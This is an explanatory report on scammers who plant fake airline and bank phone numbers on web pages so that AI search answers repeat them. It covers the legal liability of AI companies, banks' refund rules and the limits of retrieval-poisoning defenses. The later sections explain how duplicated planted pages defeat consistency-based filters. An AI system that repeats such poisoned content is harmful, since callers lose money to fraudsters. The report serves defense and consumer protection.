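A count of false answers matters more than striking examples. If the researchers asked a question 300 times and got the false phone number in six answers, the observed rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. The 294 clean answers belong in the report too, because nobody can calculate a rate without them. OpenAI could then ask the same question 300 times and compare. Either three or ten false answers would broadly agree with the researchers' result, even if no particular answer came up twice.

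OpenAI could also test directly whether the suspect page is the cause, which an outsider can't easily do. It could run the question several hundred times with the page available to the model and several hundred times with it blocked. If the false number appears in 2% of the answers when the page is available and never when it's blocked, the page is very likely responsible. If the number appears equally often in both cases, the model may be getting it from another copy or a different source.

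Finally, someone has to establish that the number is false. Calling it helps, but as the accredited travel agencies show, a person who sounds plausible may work for a legitimate business unconnected to the airline. The quickest way to check the number is to ask the company named on the page.

### "Our systems were not breached"

This makes the impersonated companies' replies harder to defend than they first seem, although their factual claim is probably right. A scammer who puts a false Delta number on a university's website hasn't touched Delta's computers, and Delta can't edit the university's files or ChatGPT's answers. A team that protects an airline's servers could reasonably conclude that the report had been sent to the wrong department.

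But the companies reportedly went further and said the problem was beyond their capacity. They can at least confirm which phone numbers are theirs, with more authority than anyone else. They can also complain to the websites that host the false pages, or pay a company such as Netcraft to get the pages removed. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Security Boulevard that security teams now need to defend the integrity of their brand's "digital identity" as well as their systems. He has a commercial interest in larger security budgets, but his description fits this scam, in which the attacker needs nothing from the company except its name.

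Globes doesn't name the companies that replied or say how many did. The researchers contacted only "some" of the affected companies, so "most" could mean a few companies or many, and it would be unfair to assume that Delta or Lufthansa was among them.

The cruise companies in the Post's 2025 story are the clearest named examples of how impersonated businesses respond. Disney and Princess didn't answer the newspaper's questions. Royal Caribbean said it shows its customer service number on its websites, apps and invoices, but Rivlin had looked in the app before he searched Google and hadn't found the number.

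## Who could be held legally responsible for a caller's loss?

The scammer is liable, but callers can rarely find the scammer to sue, so most who recover any money get it from a bank or card company. No court appears to have ordered an AI company to compensate someone who called a planted number. Most pending lawsuits over AI answers concern false statements an AI system made about people or businesses.

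### The scammer

Someone who takes money while posing as airline staff commits fraud, which is a crime and also lets the victim sue for damages. In the United States, an FTC rule in force since 2024 bans impersonating a business and lets the agency seek refunds in court.

Suing the call center is difficult in practice because a caller has only a phone number and perhaps an unfamiliar company name on a card statement. The call center may also be abroad, like the one The DFIR Report traced to Rajasthan, and suing it over a few hundred dollars would cost more than the caller lost.

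An accredited travel agency that let a caller believe it was the airline is easier to pursue, because it has a known address and could lose its accreditation. But it probably sold a real ticket, so the dispute depends on what the agent said on the phone.

### Section 230 and the AI company

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. According to *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026), the protection doesn't apply if the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content.

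One of the earliest Section 230 cases involved a planted phone number. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), an anonymous user posted ads for offensive T-shirts on AOL with Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran received abusive calls and complained to AOL, but more ads appeared and the calls continued. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even though it knew about the posts.

Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google (2019) involved something closer to an AI answer. Legitimate locksmiths complained that search engines were showing scam locksmiths at false locations on their maps. The search engines had changed the form of the scammers' information by turning addresses and other location details into map pins. The appeals court still treated the pins as the scammers' information and dismissed the case.

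Google could argue that an AI Overview does the same with a planted number, since the scammer supplied both the number and the airline's name. A caller could answer that Google's model wrote the sentence they relied on. The outcome may depend on what the model added. Suppose a scammer's PDF gives a number for "Norvane Air reservations" (the invented airline from earlier). If the AI answer repeats only that, all the false information came from the scammer. If the model calls the number "Norvane's official hotline" and the PDF doesn't, the model has added a false claim that makes the number more convincing. If the model invented the number, Section 230 should offer little protection, because nobody else provided it.

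Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, an AI company has its best defense when its system copied the fake number accurately, which is what usually happens in this scam.

A March 2026 ruling in Bouck v. Meta may weaken that defense. If other courts follow it, Baran and colleagues think, platforms may lose Section 230 protection for ads that their own generative AI tools produce. They contrast these tools with ones that suggest keywords or select an audience, which courts have treated as neutral even when the platform knew advertisers were using them unlawfully. An AI Overview is like a generated ad in that the company's model writes the text. But the case was about advertising, and the opinion doesn't settle what happens when a model copies a phone number from a web page.

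### Where the lawsuits over AI answers stand

Wolf River Electric v. Google involves the largest documented business loss. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar panel installer, alleges that AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and alleges that one customer ended a $150,000 contract over the answers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). In January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The decision didn't address whether Google was liable.

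In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. The judge applied ordinary defamation law and a low standard, under which a case can proceed if the claim could possibly succeed. Google argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Google didn't seek dismissal under Section 230, so the ruling doesn't show whether that law protects AI answers.

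James Keene, an author who says he was an FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews that allegedly described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in September and that Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. He alleges that Google privately apologized in 2025 but kept publishing false statements about him.

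These plaintiffs all allege that the AI system made claims its sources didn't support. Wolf River says none of the linked pages mentioned such a lawsuit, and Keene says the Wikipedia article Google cited didn't say he was serving a life sentence. Starbuck alleges that the AI tools made up their sources. When a scammer plants a fake phone number, however, the number usually does appear in the source. Google could lose all three cases and still argue that Section 230 protects it when its AI accurately copies a scammer's page.

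Defamation law protects the reputation of the person a false statement describes. A false Lufthansa number doesn't damage the caller's reputation, so the caller would need another kind of claim. The most likely one is negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on.

### What a caller would have to prove

Even without Section 230, an American caller would have to persuade a court that the AI company owed them a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to impose this duty for statements made to the general public, especially when the only harm is financial. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

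The comparison is imperfect because Putnam published a book that other people had written, while Google's own model writes an AI Overview. Google can also change an answer after a complaint, which a publisher can't do with a book it has already sold. But Winter shows how difficult these claims can be even after a serious physical injury, and most callers have lost only money.

Disclaimers are another obstacle. In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of their warnings, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the judge in Keene's case treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact. Adams also left Google's disclaimers for later, because the court didn't yet know what they said or who had seen them.

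OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes helped it win Walters v. OpenAI in a Georgia court in 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about a radio host, but the journalist didn't believe it. A caller's case would differ on that point, since dialing the number and paying is good evidence that the caller believed the answer. It is harder to say whether that belief was reasonable after such a warning.

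The caller must also prove what the AI answer contained, and many people dial the number without taking a screenshot. The scammer's crime came between the answer and the loss, so the AI company could argue that it didn't legally cause the loss. A claim for $768, the amount Alex Rivlin agreed to pay the fake cruise line agent, wouldn't cover a lawyer's fees. A class action could combine many small claims, but callers might have seen different answers and lost money in different ways.

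The FTC can take action even if no caller sues. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation could matter here if it covered misleading promises about accuracy or safeguards, but it isn't known to concern planted phone numbers. A subpoena also isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

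### The German rulings

German courts have gone further in treating AI answers as Google's own statements. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google in a case brought by two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). A search for one company's name with the German word for "scam" had produced an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion of a scam. It also linked the publishers to businesses they said they had no connection with.

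The court treated the text as Google's own for two main reasons. Google's AI had organized the material in its own words, with a summary, a list of typical tricks and advice for customers. More importantly, the AI Overview made claims that weren't in any of the linked pages. The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, because the text was complete in itself and gave them no reason to. It added that if every AI Overview needed checking, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

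A caller could use the first reason and the point about links. The second reason doesn't fit a planted number, because the number does appear on the scammer's page. The court thought Google could check an AI Overview against its sources, but a planted number would pass that check.

A caller would also need damages, which the ruling doesn't award the publishers. It is an interim injunction, a temporary court order that bars Google from repeating the statements and carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal.

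Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled for the operator of a search engine with the same AI features. A perfume company wanted to stop AI answers from using its brand names in lists of cheaper imitations. The court found that the operator didn't control the text and only provided the technical means for presenting other people's content.

The law firm Grünecker sees a clear disagreement between the two courts. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favors the Berlin approach and argues that AI summaries depend on users' questions and outside sources. But the cases concerned different laws. Trademark law required the perfume company to show that the operator had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which isn't the test for a false statement about a business. The facts also differed, because the websites in the Berlin case really did compare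 the perfumes and the AI answers reported what was there. An AI answer that repeats a planted phone number likewise reports what was on a website, which helps the AI company.

A third ruling concerned Google's AI Mode, which had confused a doctor with another professor and said the doctor had that professor's criminal conviction. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the doctor complained on the day he learned of the error and that Google declined to act. A court in Aachen then issued an injunction. As in Munich, the false statement came from combining information about different people or businesses, not from copying a scammer.

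### What European law offers a caller

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits the liability of services that transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information. A hosting service, such as a video platform, is generally not liable for what its users upload unless it knows the material is illegal and fails to act quickly. The Act defines search engines but doesn't place them in one of these three categories, and has no category for AI answers. The Munich court ruled that the hosting protection didn't cover the AI Overview because the text was Google's own.

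Even without that protection, Google would be liable to a caller only if the caller had a claim under national law. In Germany, the general negligence rule covers harm to health, property and similar rights, but usually not purely financial losses. The German Civil Code also says that a person who gives advice isn't liable for losses from following it unless a contract, a tort or another law makes them liable.

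The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a company's breach of the Act. It requires the largest search engines, including Google's, to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content. A caller might argue that Google neglected the risk of planted phone numbers, but would have to prove that Google breached the Act and that the breach caused their loss.

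The revised Product Liability Directive gives a caller no claim for money sent to a fake airline. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, but only when the defect causes death, injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data. Its introductory text expressly excludes purely financial loss, such as the caller's, as a basis for liability.

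In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires search services to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, including fraud. The regulator, Ofcom, considers an AI tool to be a search service if it searches multiple websites. Ofcom can fine companies that breach their duties, but the fines don't go to the victims.

Israel's Payment Services Law of 2019 limits a customer's liability when someone else misuses their card or account, but this limit concerns the payment company, not the AI company.

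### The questions no court has decided

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects an AI answer that accurately repeats a planted number, or whether adding a word like "official" changes that. It's also undecided whether an AI company owes a duty of care to someone who loses only money by relying on its answer. In Europe, the Munich ruling allows for a different result when the false information comes directly from a linked page.

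The legal effect of warning Google about a fake number is equally unclear. If Section 230 applies, the Zeran ruling suggests Google would be protected even after someone reported the number. If it doesn't apply, ignoring the report could be strong evidence of negligence. Under the Digital Services Act, a sufficiently precise report can end a hosting service's protection by giving it knowledge of the content.

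The Israeli researchers' reports to Google and OpenAI could therefore matter in a future case, but a caller would have to show that the reports included the number the caller dialed.

### The website with the planted page

In the United States, Section 230 gives YouTube or Yelp a stronger defense than it gives an AI company, because the scammer wrote the text and the site only displayed it. A university with an open upload form could probably use the same defense. A caller might instead argue that the university was careless with its security, but would have to show that it had a duty to protect strangers from a fraud committed through its website. Many callers never visit that site, which makes it even harder to connect the university to their loss.

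In Europe, websites have more reason to act on complaints. If someone sends YouTube a precise report of a fake bank phone number in a video description and YouTube leaves the number up, it may lose its protection from liability as a host.

### The impersonated company

An airline generally isn't responsible when a stranger uses its name, because it didn't publish the false number or receive any of the money. A caller might have a better argument if the airline's own mistake contributed to the loss, for example by printing a dead phone number on the ticket, as happened to Marcia Hannon. But the airline could reply that its mistake didn't force the caller to trust the next number they found.

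Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), sometimes cited as a precedent for AI liability, concerned only an airline's own chatbot. The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

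Moffatt was Air Canada's customer and asked about its fares on its own website. Air Canada knew its policy and could have corrected the chatbot. Someone who gets a false Air Canada number from ChatGPT has none of those links to the airline, and OpenAI didn't sell them the ticket. The case would be much more relevant if an airline's own chatbot searched the web and gave a customer a planted number. Even then, other courts could consider the tribunal's decision but wouldn't have to follow it.

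### The bank or card company

The caller's refund rights depend mainly on how the money left their account. The table compares the main rules for consumers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The caller agreed to a credit card payment but didn't get the promised service | Can dispute the charge, normally within 60 days of the statement | For items costing over £100 and up to £30,000, the card company can share the seller's liability |
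| The scammer charged the credit card without permission | Caller bears at most $50 | Caller usually bears at most £35 |
| The scammer moved money out of the bank account | Caller bears at most $50 if they report it within two business days, but possibly much more if they wait | Caller usually bears at most £35, unless they were grossly negligent |
| The caller approved a bank transfer | No general federal right to a refund | Refund of up to £85,000, minus up to £100, for most transfers within the country |

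The difference between the last two rows can decide whether an American gets any money back. Suppose a caller reads a one-time code to a fake Chase employee, who uses it to transfer $3,000. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, has interpreted the law to treat this as an unauthorized transfer, even though the scammer tricked the caller into revealing the code. A caller who reports it within two business days should lose no more than $50. But if the scammer persuades the caller to send the money themselves, the caller may lose the full $3,000. The payment network Zelle requires its banks to refund victims of some impostor scams, but that is a private rule with its own conditions.

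A British caller who loses £3,000 by approving a transfer should get at least £2,900 back. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, and a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. It also excludes ordinary disputes with a seller, so a caller who was overcharged by an agency for a real ticket may find it harder to get a refund.

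In the European Union, customers generally bear no more than €50 of an unauthorized payment unless they were grossly negligent, but they have had no EU-wide right to a refund for transfers they approved. In November 2025, negotiators agreed on new payment services rules that would require a bank to refund a customer who approved a payment because a scammer posed as the bank, provided the customer reports it to the police and the bank. A customer who called a fake Lufthansa line wouldn't qualify under this provision.

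The agreement also makes online platforms liable to banks that have refunded victims, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. This could clearly apply to a video site that left a fake bank phone number online after someone reported it. It's less clear whether the rule would cover an AI answer, because EU law distinguishes online platforms, which publish what their users upload, from search engines.

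## What would stop planted numbers from reaching callers?

The most direct fix would be for AI systems to give a phone number only if it appears on the company's own website, and otherwise to link to the site. No published test shows how well this would work for phone numbers, and it would cause trouble for some honest businesses. For now, callers have to check the company's website themselves. Others could stop a planted number earlier, starting with whoever runs the website it's on.

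### Checking posts before AI systems find them

A planted page does no harm until a search engine or AI system finds it, so websites have some time to catch it, but many don't seem to use that time. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 22 publishing platforms linked to websites that AI systems often cite. On 15 of them, barriers to opening an account and posting were low or medium. On 18, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible review.

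The team then published articles about an invented concept, and 8 of 10 AI search systems cited them within seven days. The fastest took about 24 hours and the slowest more than five days, so a website that reviewed new posts daily would have caught the articles before most of those systems cited them. But when the team paid a GEO vendor $14 to post about a made-up research topic, one AI system cited a post within an hour.

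Holding a post for review is safer than deleting it later. When a new account posts a phone number, a review site could hold the post until someone has checked it. This would take staff time and annoy some honest users, and scammers could try to get around it by writing the digits as words.

A cheaper option is for a university to tell search engines not to list files uploaded through its forms. People who upload these files rarely need strangers to find them on Google. This won't help if hackers control the site, because they can change the setting back.

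Globes reported that archived copies make deleting planted numbers less effective, but the experiments suggest that deletion still helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues found that one article on a platform an AI system favored had more impact than over 20 similar posts elsewhere. Even 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site remained uncited after a week. If the same is true of phone numbers, deleting one from a few favored websites would greatly reduce its reach. AI companies could also have their systems ignore web archives when someone asks for a current phone number, since archives hold old versions of pages.

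### Disconnecting the phone number

If a carrier disconnects a planted number, every copy of it stops working for the scammer, including those in archives. In the study of social media scams described earlier, disconnecting one number would have made about 1,060 posts useless to the scammer, on average. The scammer can rent another number quickly, but has to publish the posts again.

There is little evidence on how often carriers do this. The false Apple Pay number that Graphika traced back to 2016 suggests that some numbers last for years.

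Carriers have reason to be careful about disconnecting numbers, because a competitor could file a false complaint to cut off a real travel agency. Someone may have to call the number first and document what the agent says. If the carrier later gives the number to a new customer, that person may get calls from people who found it on an old page, much like the Spanish engineer. It would be better to play a recorded warning on the disconnected line for a while.

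### Making the real number easier to find

Google (2021) advises companies to publish a contact page that visitors and Google's crawler can easily find, and to list every way of getting help. The invented Norvane Air could publish a page with the sentence "To change a Norvane Air flight from the United States, call" and the number, instead of two menus. It could also use structured data, which is a set of labels in a page's code that identify each item for software. The labels don't prove that a number is genuine, because a scammer can use them too.

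Companies could do much more to improve their contact pages, since most of the sources cited in Seer Interactive's test were third-party sites. But Seer didn't test whether the answers got better after a company rewrote its page. The main drawback of making a phone number easier to find is probably more calls, which some companies may be trying to avoid by hiding the number.

Companies can also check AI systems for false numbers, but this takes many queries. Reliably catching a number that appears in 2% of answers requires asking the same question 149 times, so checking five questions for each of 40 countries on three AI systems would take Norvane 89,400 queries. Searching the web for pages that show Norvane's name beside a number it doesn't own would be cheaper. Graphika recommends that banks track known scam numbers and other signals that recur across planted pages.

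Sharing these findings would help because fake call centers reuse numbers. Aurascape found the same number for Emirates and British Airways, so a report from either airline could have protected customers of both. AI companies could also distrust a number that appears under several competitors' names, though they would need exceptions for travel agencies and for airlines that share a call center. Scammers could respond by renting a separate number for each company, but this would cost them more.

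### Google's filters and warnings

Google already bans pages that pretend to offer a company's official support or give false contact information for it. On May 15, 2026, it clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* quotes the old and new definitions of spam, and the old one mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. The clarification came four months before the Dark Sourcery study, so the rule alone wasn't enough to keep planted numbers out.

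Google has reported some success in enforcing its rules. Its *Fighting Scams on Search* (2025) reports that new protections reduced scam attacks on airline-related searches by more than 80%. Bawa and Parakh (2025) write in *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* that this greatly reduced the risk of calling a scammer. But neither source gives a starting figure, and an 80% cut still leaves one in five attacks. Scammers can also move to other industries. Three months later, The Washington Post reported on the AI Overview that misled Alex Rivlin, which concerned a cruise line.

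Google usually presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its website, which probably helps scammers. The presumption makes sense for a university's new course page, but it also benefits a planted PDF with an airline's name on it. Google could make an exception when a page gives contact details for an unrelated company. It can already treat part of a website separately from the main domain for some results in Europe.

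Google also has a dedicated search feature for official customer service information, according to *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (Courington, 2025). AI Overviews could check phone numbers against it, but Courington doesn't say whether they do. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced anything similar for ChatGPT.

Two newer measures work at other stages. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) describes a milder warning that Google added to Chrome in October 2026 for pages it only suspects of being scams. Someone who dials a number straight from an AI Overview never opens the page, so they won't see the warning. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports new safeguards against screen-sharing scams. These safeguards might still protect a caller who has already reached a fake call center.

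### What happens when most of the pages are planted

Researchers have developed many defenses against false pages in retrieval. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that consistency-based filters assume a false page will disagree with the other evidence. That assumption fails when scammers have published more pages than the company.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that illustrates the problem. A language model first answers the question using one retrieved page at a time. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The software finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The language model writes its final answer from that group alone.

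This method resisted attacks with false facts and hidden instructions better than earlier ones, and it stayed accurate when there was no attack. But the mathematical guarantee assumes the attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved pages, or 4 out of 20. Even with a perfect contradiction detector, the guarantee would hold only if the attacker controlled fewer than half. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on ordinary text and 70.2% on a deliberately difficult test. It might also mark two genuine phone numbers for the same airline as a contradiction.

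If the system retrieves Norvane's contact page and six planted pages with the same false number, the planted pages form the largest matching group, and the method throws out the only page with the real number. The method also takes more computing, because 20 pages require 20 separate answers and 190 comparisons before the final answer.

Other defenses would have similar trouble with copies. *RAGuard* (2026) trains the search component to rank false documents lower, then answers the question again with each document removed in turn. Removing one of six copies would probably not change the answer, because the other five remain. An unrelated method with the same name, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), retrieves more documents, which gives the official page a better chance of being included, and then filters them. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented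 Generation* (2026), the filter checks how similar the documents are and how predictable their text is. So it might catch exact copies, but scammers can reword them.

Counting copies as one source would help. Models make poor use of notes about which reports share an origin, so software should merge the copies before the model sees them. For phone numbers, the software can start by grouping pages that give the same number for the same company. But several legitimate sites may repeat a genuine number, so the groups alone don't show which number is right.

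The table compares four rules for the Norvane question, with six planted pages among the results.

| Rule | Norvane's contact page is also retrieved | Norvane's contact page is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the largest group of pages that agree | False number | False number |
| Count the copies as one page | A tie, which the search ranking decides | False number |
| Give only a number from Norvane's website | Real number | No number until the system searches that website |
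| Link to Norvane instead of giving a number | Link to the contact page | Link to the home page |

The last two rules do better because they don't choose a number by counting how many pages list it. Their main weakness is that the AI system has to identify Norvane's real website, and scammers build convincing imitations. For well-known brands, an AI company could keep a checked list of web addresses. Its system would also have to ignore customer forums on those websites, where a scammer could post a number. Courington mentions that scammers exploit web vulnerabilities to display false numbers, so they may even get one onto the real site.

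Linking instead of giving a number is the simpler rule and avoids copying errors, but stressed passengers would then have to find their way through Norvane's menus, and some would give up and search again.

A verified directory could be an alternative, but it would have to list the right kind of number. If Seer's two checks covered the same answers, a rule based on Google Business Profiles would have rejected at least 37% of the AI systems' numbers (64% minus 27%) even though the companies had published them.

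Verification can also fail, because checking who paid for an ad doesn't establish that they work for the company it names. Which?'s *Scammers are hiding behind Google's ‘click-to-call’ ads* describes scammers who passed Google's identity checks for advertisers and impersonated the British mobile network Three.

### Honest businesses that the rules could hurt

A small plumbing firm may have no website or verified listing, only entries in local directories. If AI systems gave only verified numbers, the firm would lose customers. But having no check can hurt small firms too. Android Authority mentions an AI Overview that sent one company's customers to a different business. A reasonable compromise would be to require a match for banks, airlines and other frequent targets, and to show a small firm's number with its source and a note that it's unconfirmed. Scammers might then impersonate more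 small firms, though each would bring them fewer callers.

Companies without a phone line need a different solution, because they have no real number that could appear instead of a planted one. Gemini gave a private person's number as customer service for PayBox, which has no WhatsApp support line, according to Freiberger. Google suggests that such companies set up a line with a recording that explains how to get help, so that search engines have an official number to show. A cheaper step is to state "We have no phone support" on the contact page, which AI systems can then quote. In Seer's test, AI systems sometimes answered that a company offered no phone support.

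A rule that allows only Norvane's number could send passengers who booked through a travel agency to the wrong place, because they may need the agency to change their tickets. Google advises companies to list the third parties they authorize, or to state that they have none. An AI answer could then include an agency's number under the agency's own name, but this wouldn't stop an authorized agency from misleading callers.

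### How to find a number safely

An FBI holiday campaign asked people to "take a beat" before responding to urgent messages. In its article on the campaign, iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* recommends relying on the back of a bank card or the company's website. Together with other consumer advice, this leads to a short procedure:

1. For a bank or card problem, call the number on the back of the card.
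2. For a booking or an account, look in the company's app, or in the contract or confirmation.
3. If there's no number there, type the company's web address by hand, copying it from a bill or ticket, and find the contact page.
4. If the website has no number either, use its chat or email. The company may not have a phone line.

Dialing carefully also helps. Scamicide's *Scam of the day April 14 2026 phony customer service number scam* (2026) warns that scammers may buy numbers one digit away from a real one. It also advises against asking Siri or Alexa for a number, because they repeat what appears at the top of search results.

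This procedure can be slow, and it doesn't always work. Marcia Hannon and Alex Rivlin both tried official channels before they searched Google.

Asking a second chatbot is quicker, but it's a weak check because both chatbots may have drawn on the same scammer's pages. Liu and colleagues found that the 20 most-cited websites differed a lot between AI systems, with an average overlap equivalent to about 7 of the 20. But scammers post on many websites at once, so two systems that cite different websites can still find the same false number. A number could therefore be false even if both chatbots give it, though a disagreement gives the caller a reason to stop and check, as Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Fake Phone Number Scams in AI Overviews* suggests.

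Asking an AI system to confirm a number isn't much better. When the Consumer NZ writer searched for an email sender's address to check it, the AI Overview presented the scam email as legitimate. Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews* recommends searching for the phone number to see whether anyone has reported it. That search can turn up useful warnings, but a lack of complaints proves little because the number may be new and the scammer's own pages may fill the results.

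### After calling a false number

Someone who realizes they have called a scammer should hang up, even if the agent is in the middle of a "refund". If they gave out card details, they should ask the card company to block the card and should dispute any charges. If they shared a bank login or a one-time code, they should call the bank immediately, because waiting can increase their share of the loss. If they installed remote access software, they should disconnect the device from the internet, remove the software, and change their passwords on another device. They should also check with the real airline that their booking is unchanged.

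The number, the time of the call and a screenshot of the AI answer will help with a dispute or complaint. Kent State University's *Artificial Intelligence Scams* lists the FTC and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center as places to report AI scams in the United States. Callers should also report the number to the impersonated company, which can ask websites to remove it.

Callers can also report the page to Google, but it may not disappear at once. Google says it uses such reports to improve its spam detection. In 2024, a Daily Herald columnist reported false numbers to Google and still saw them 24 hours later.

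Victims should take particular care when looking up where to report the fraud, because scammers plant numbers for those searches too.
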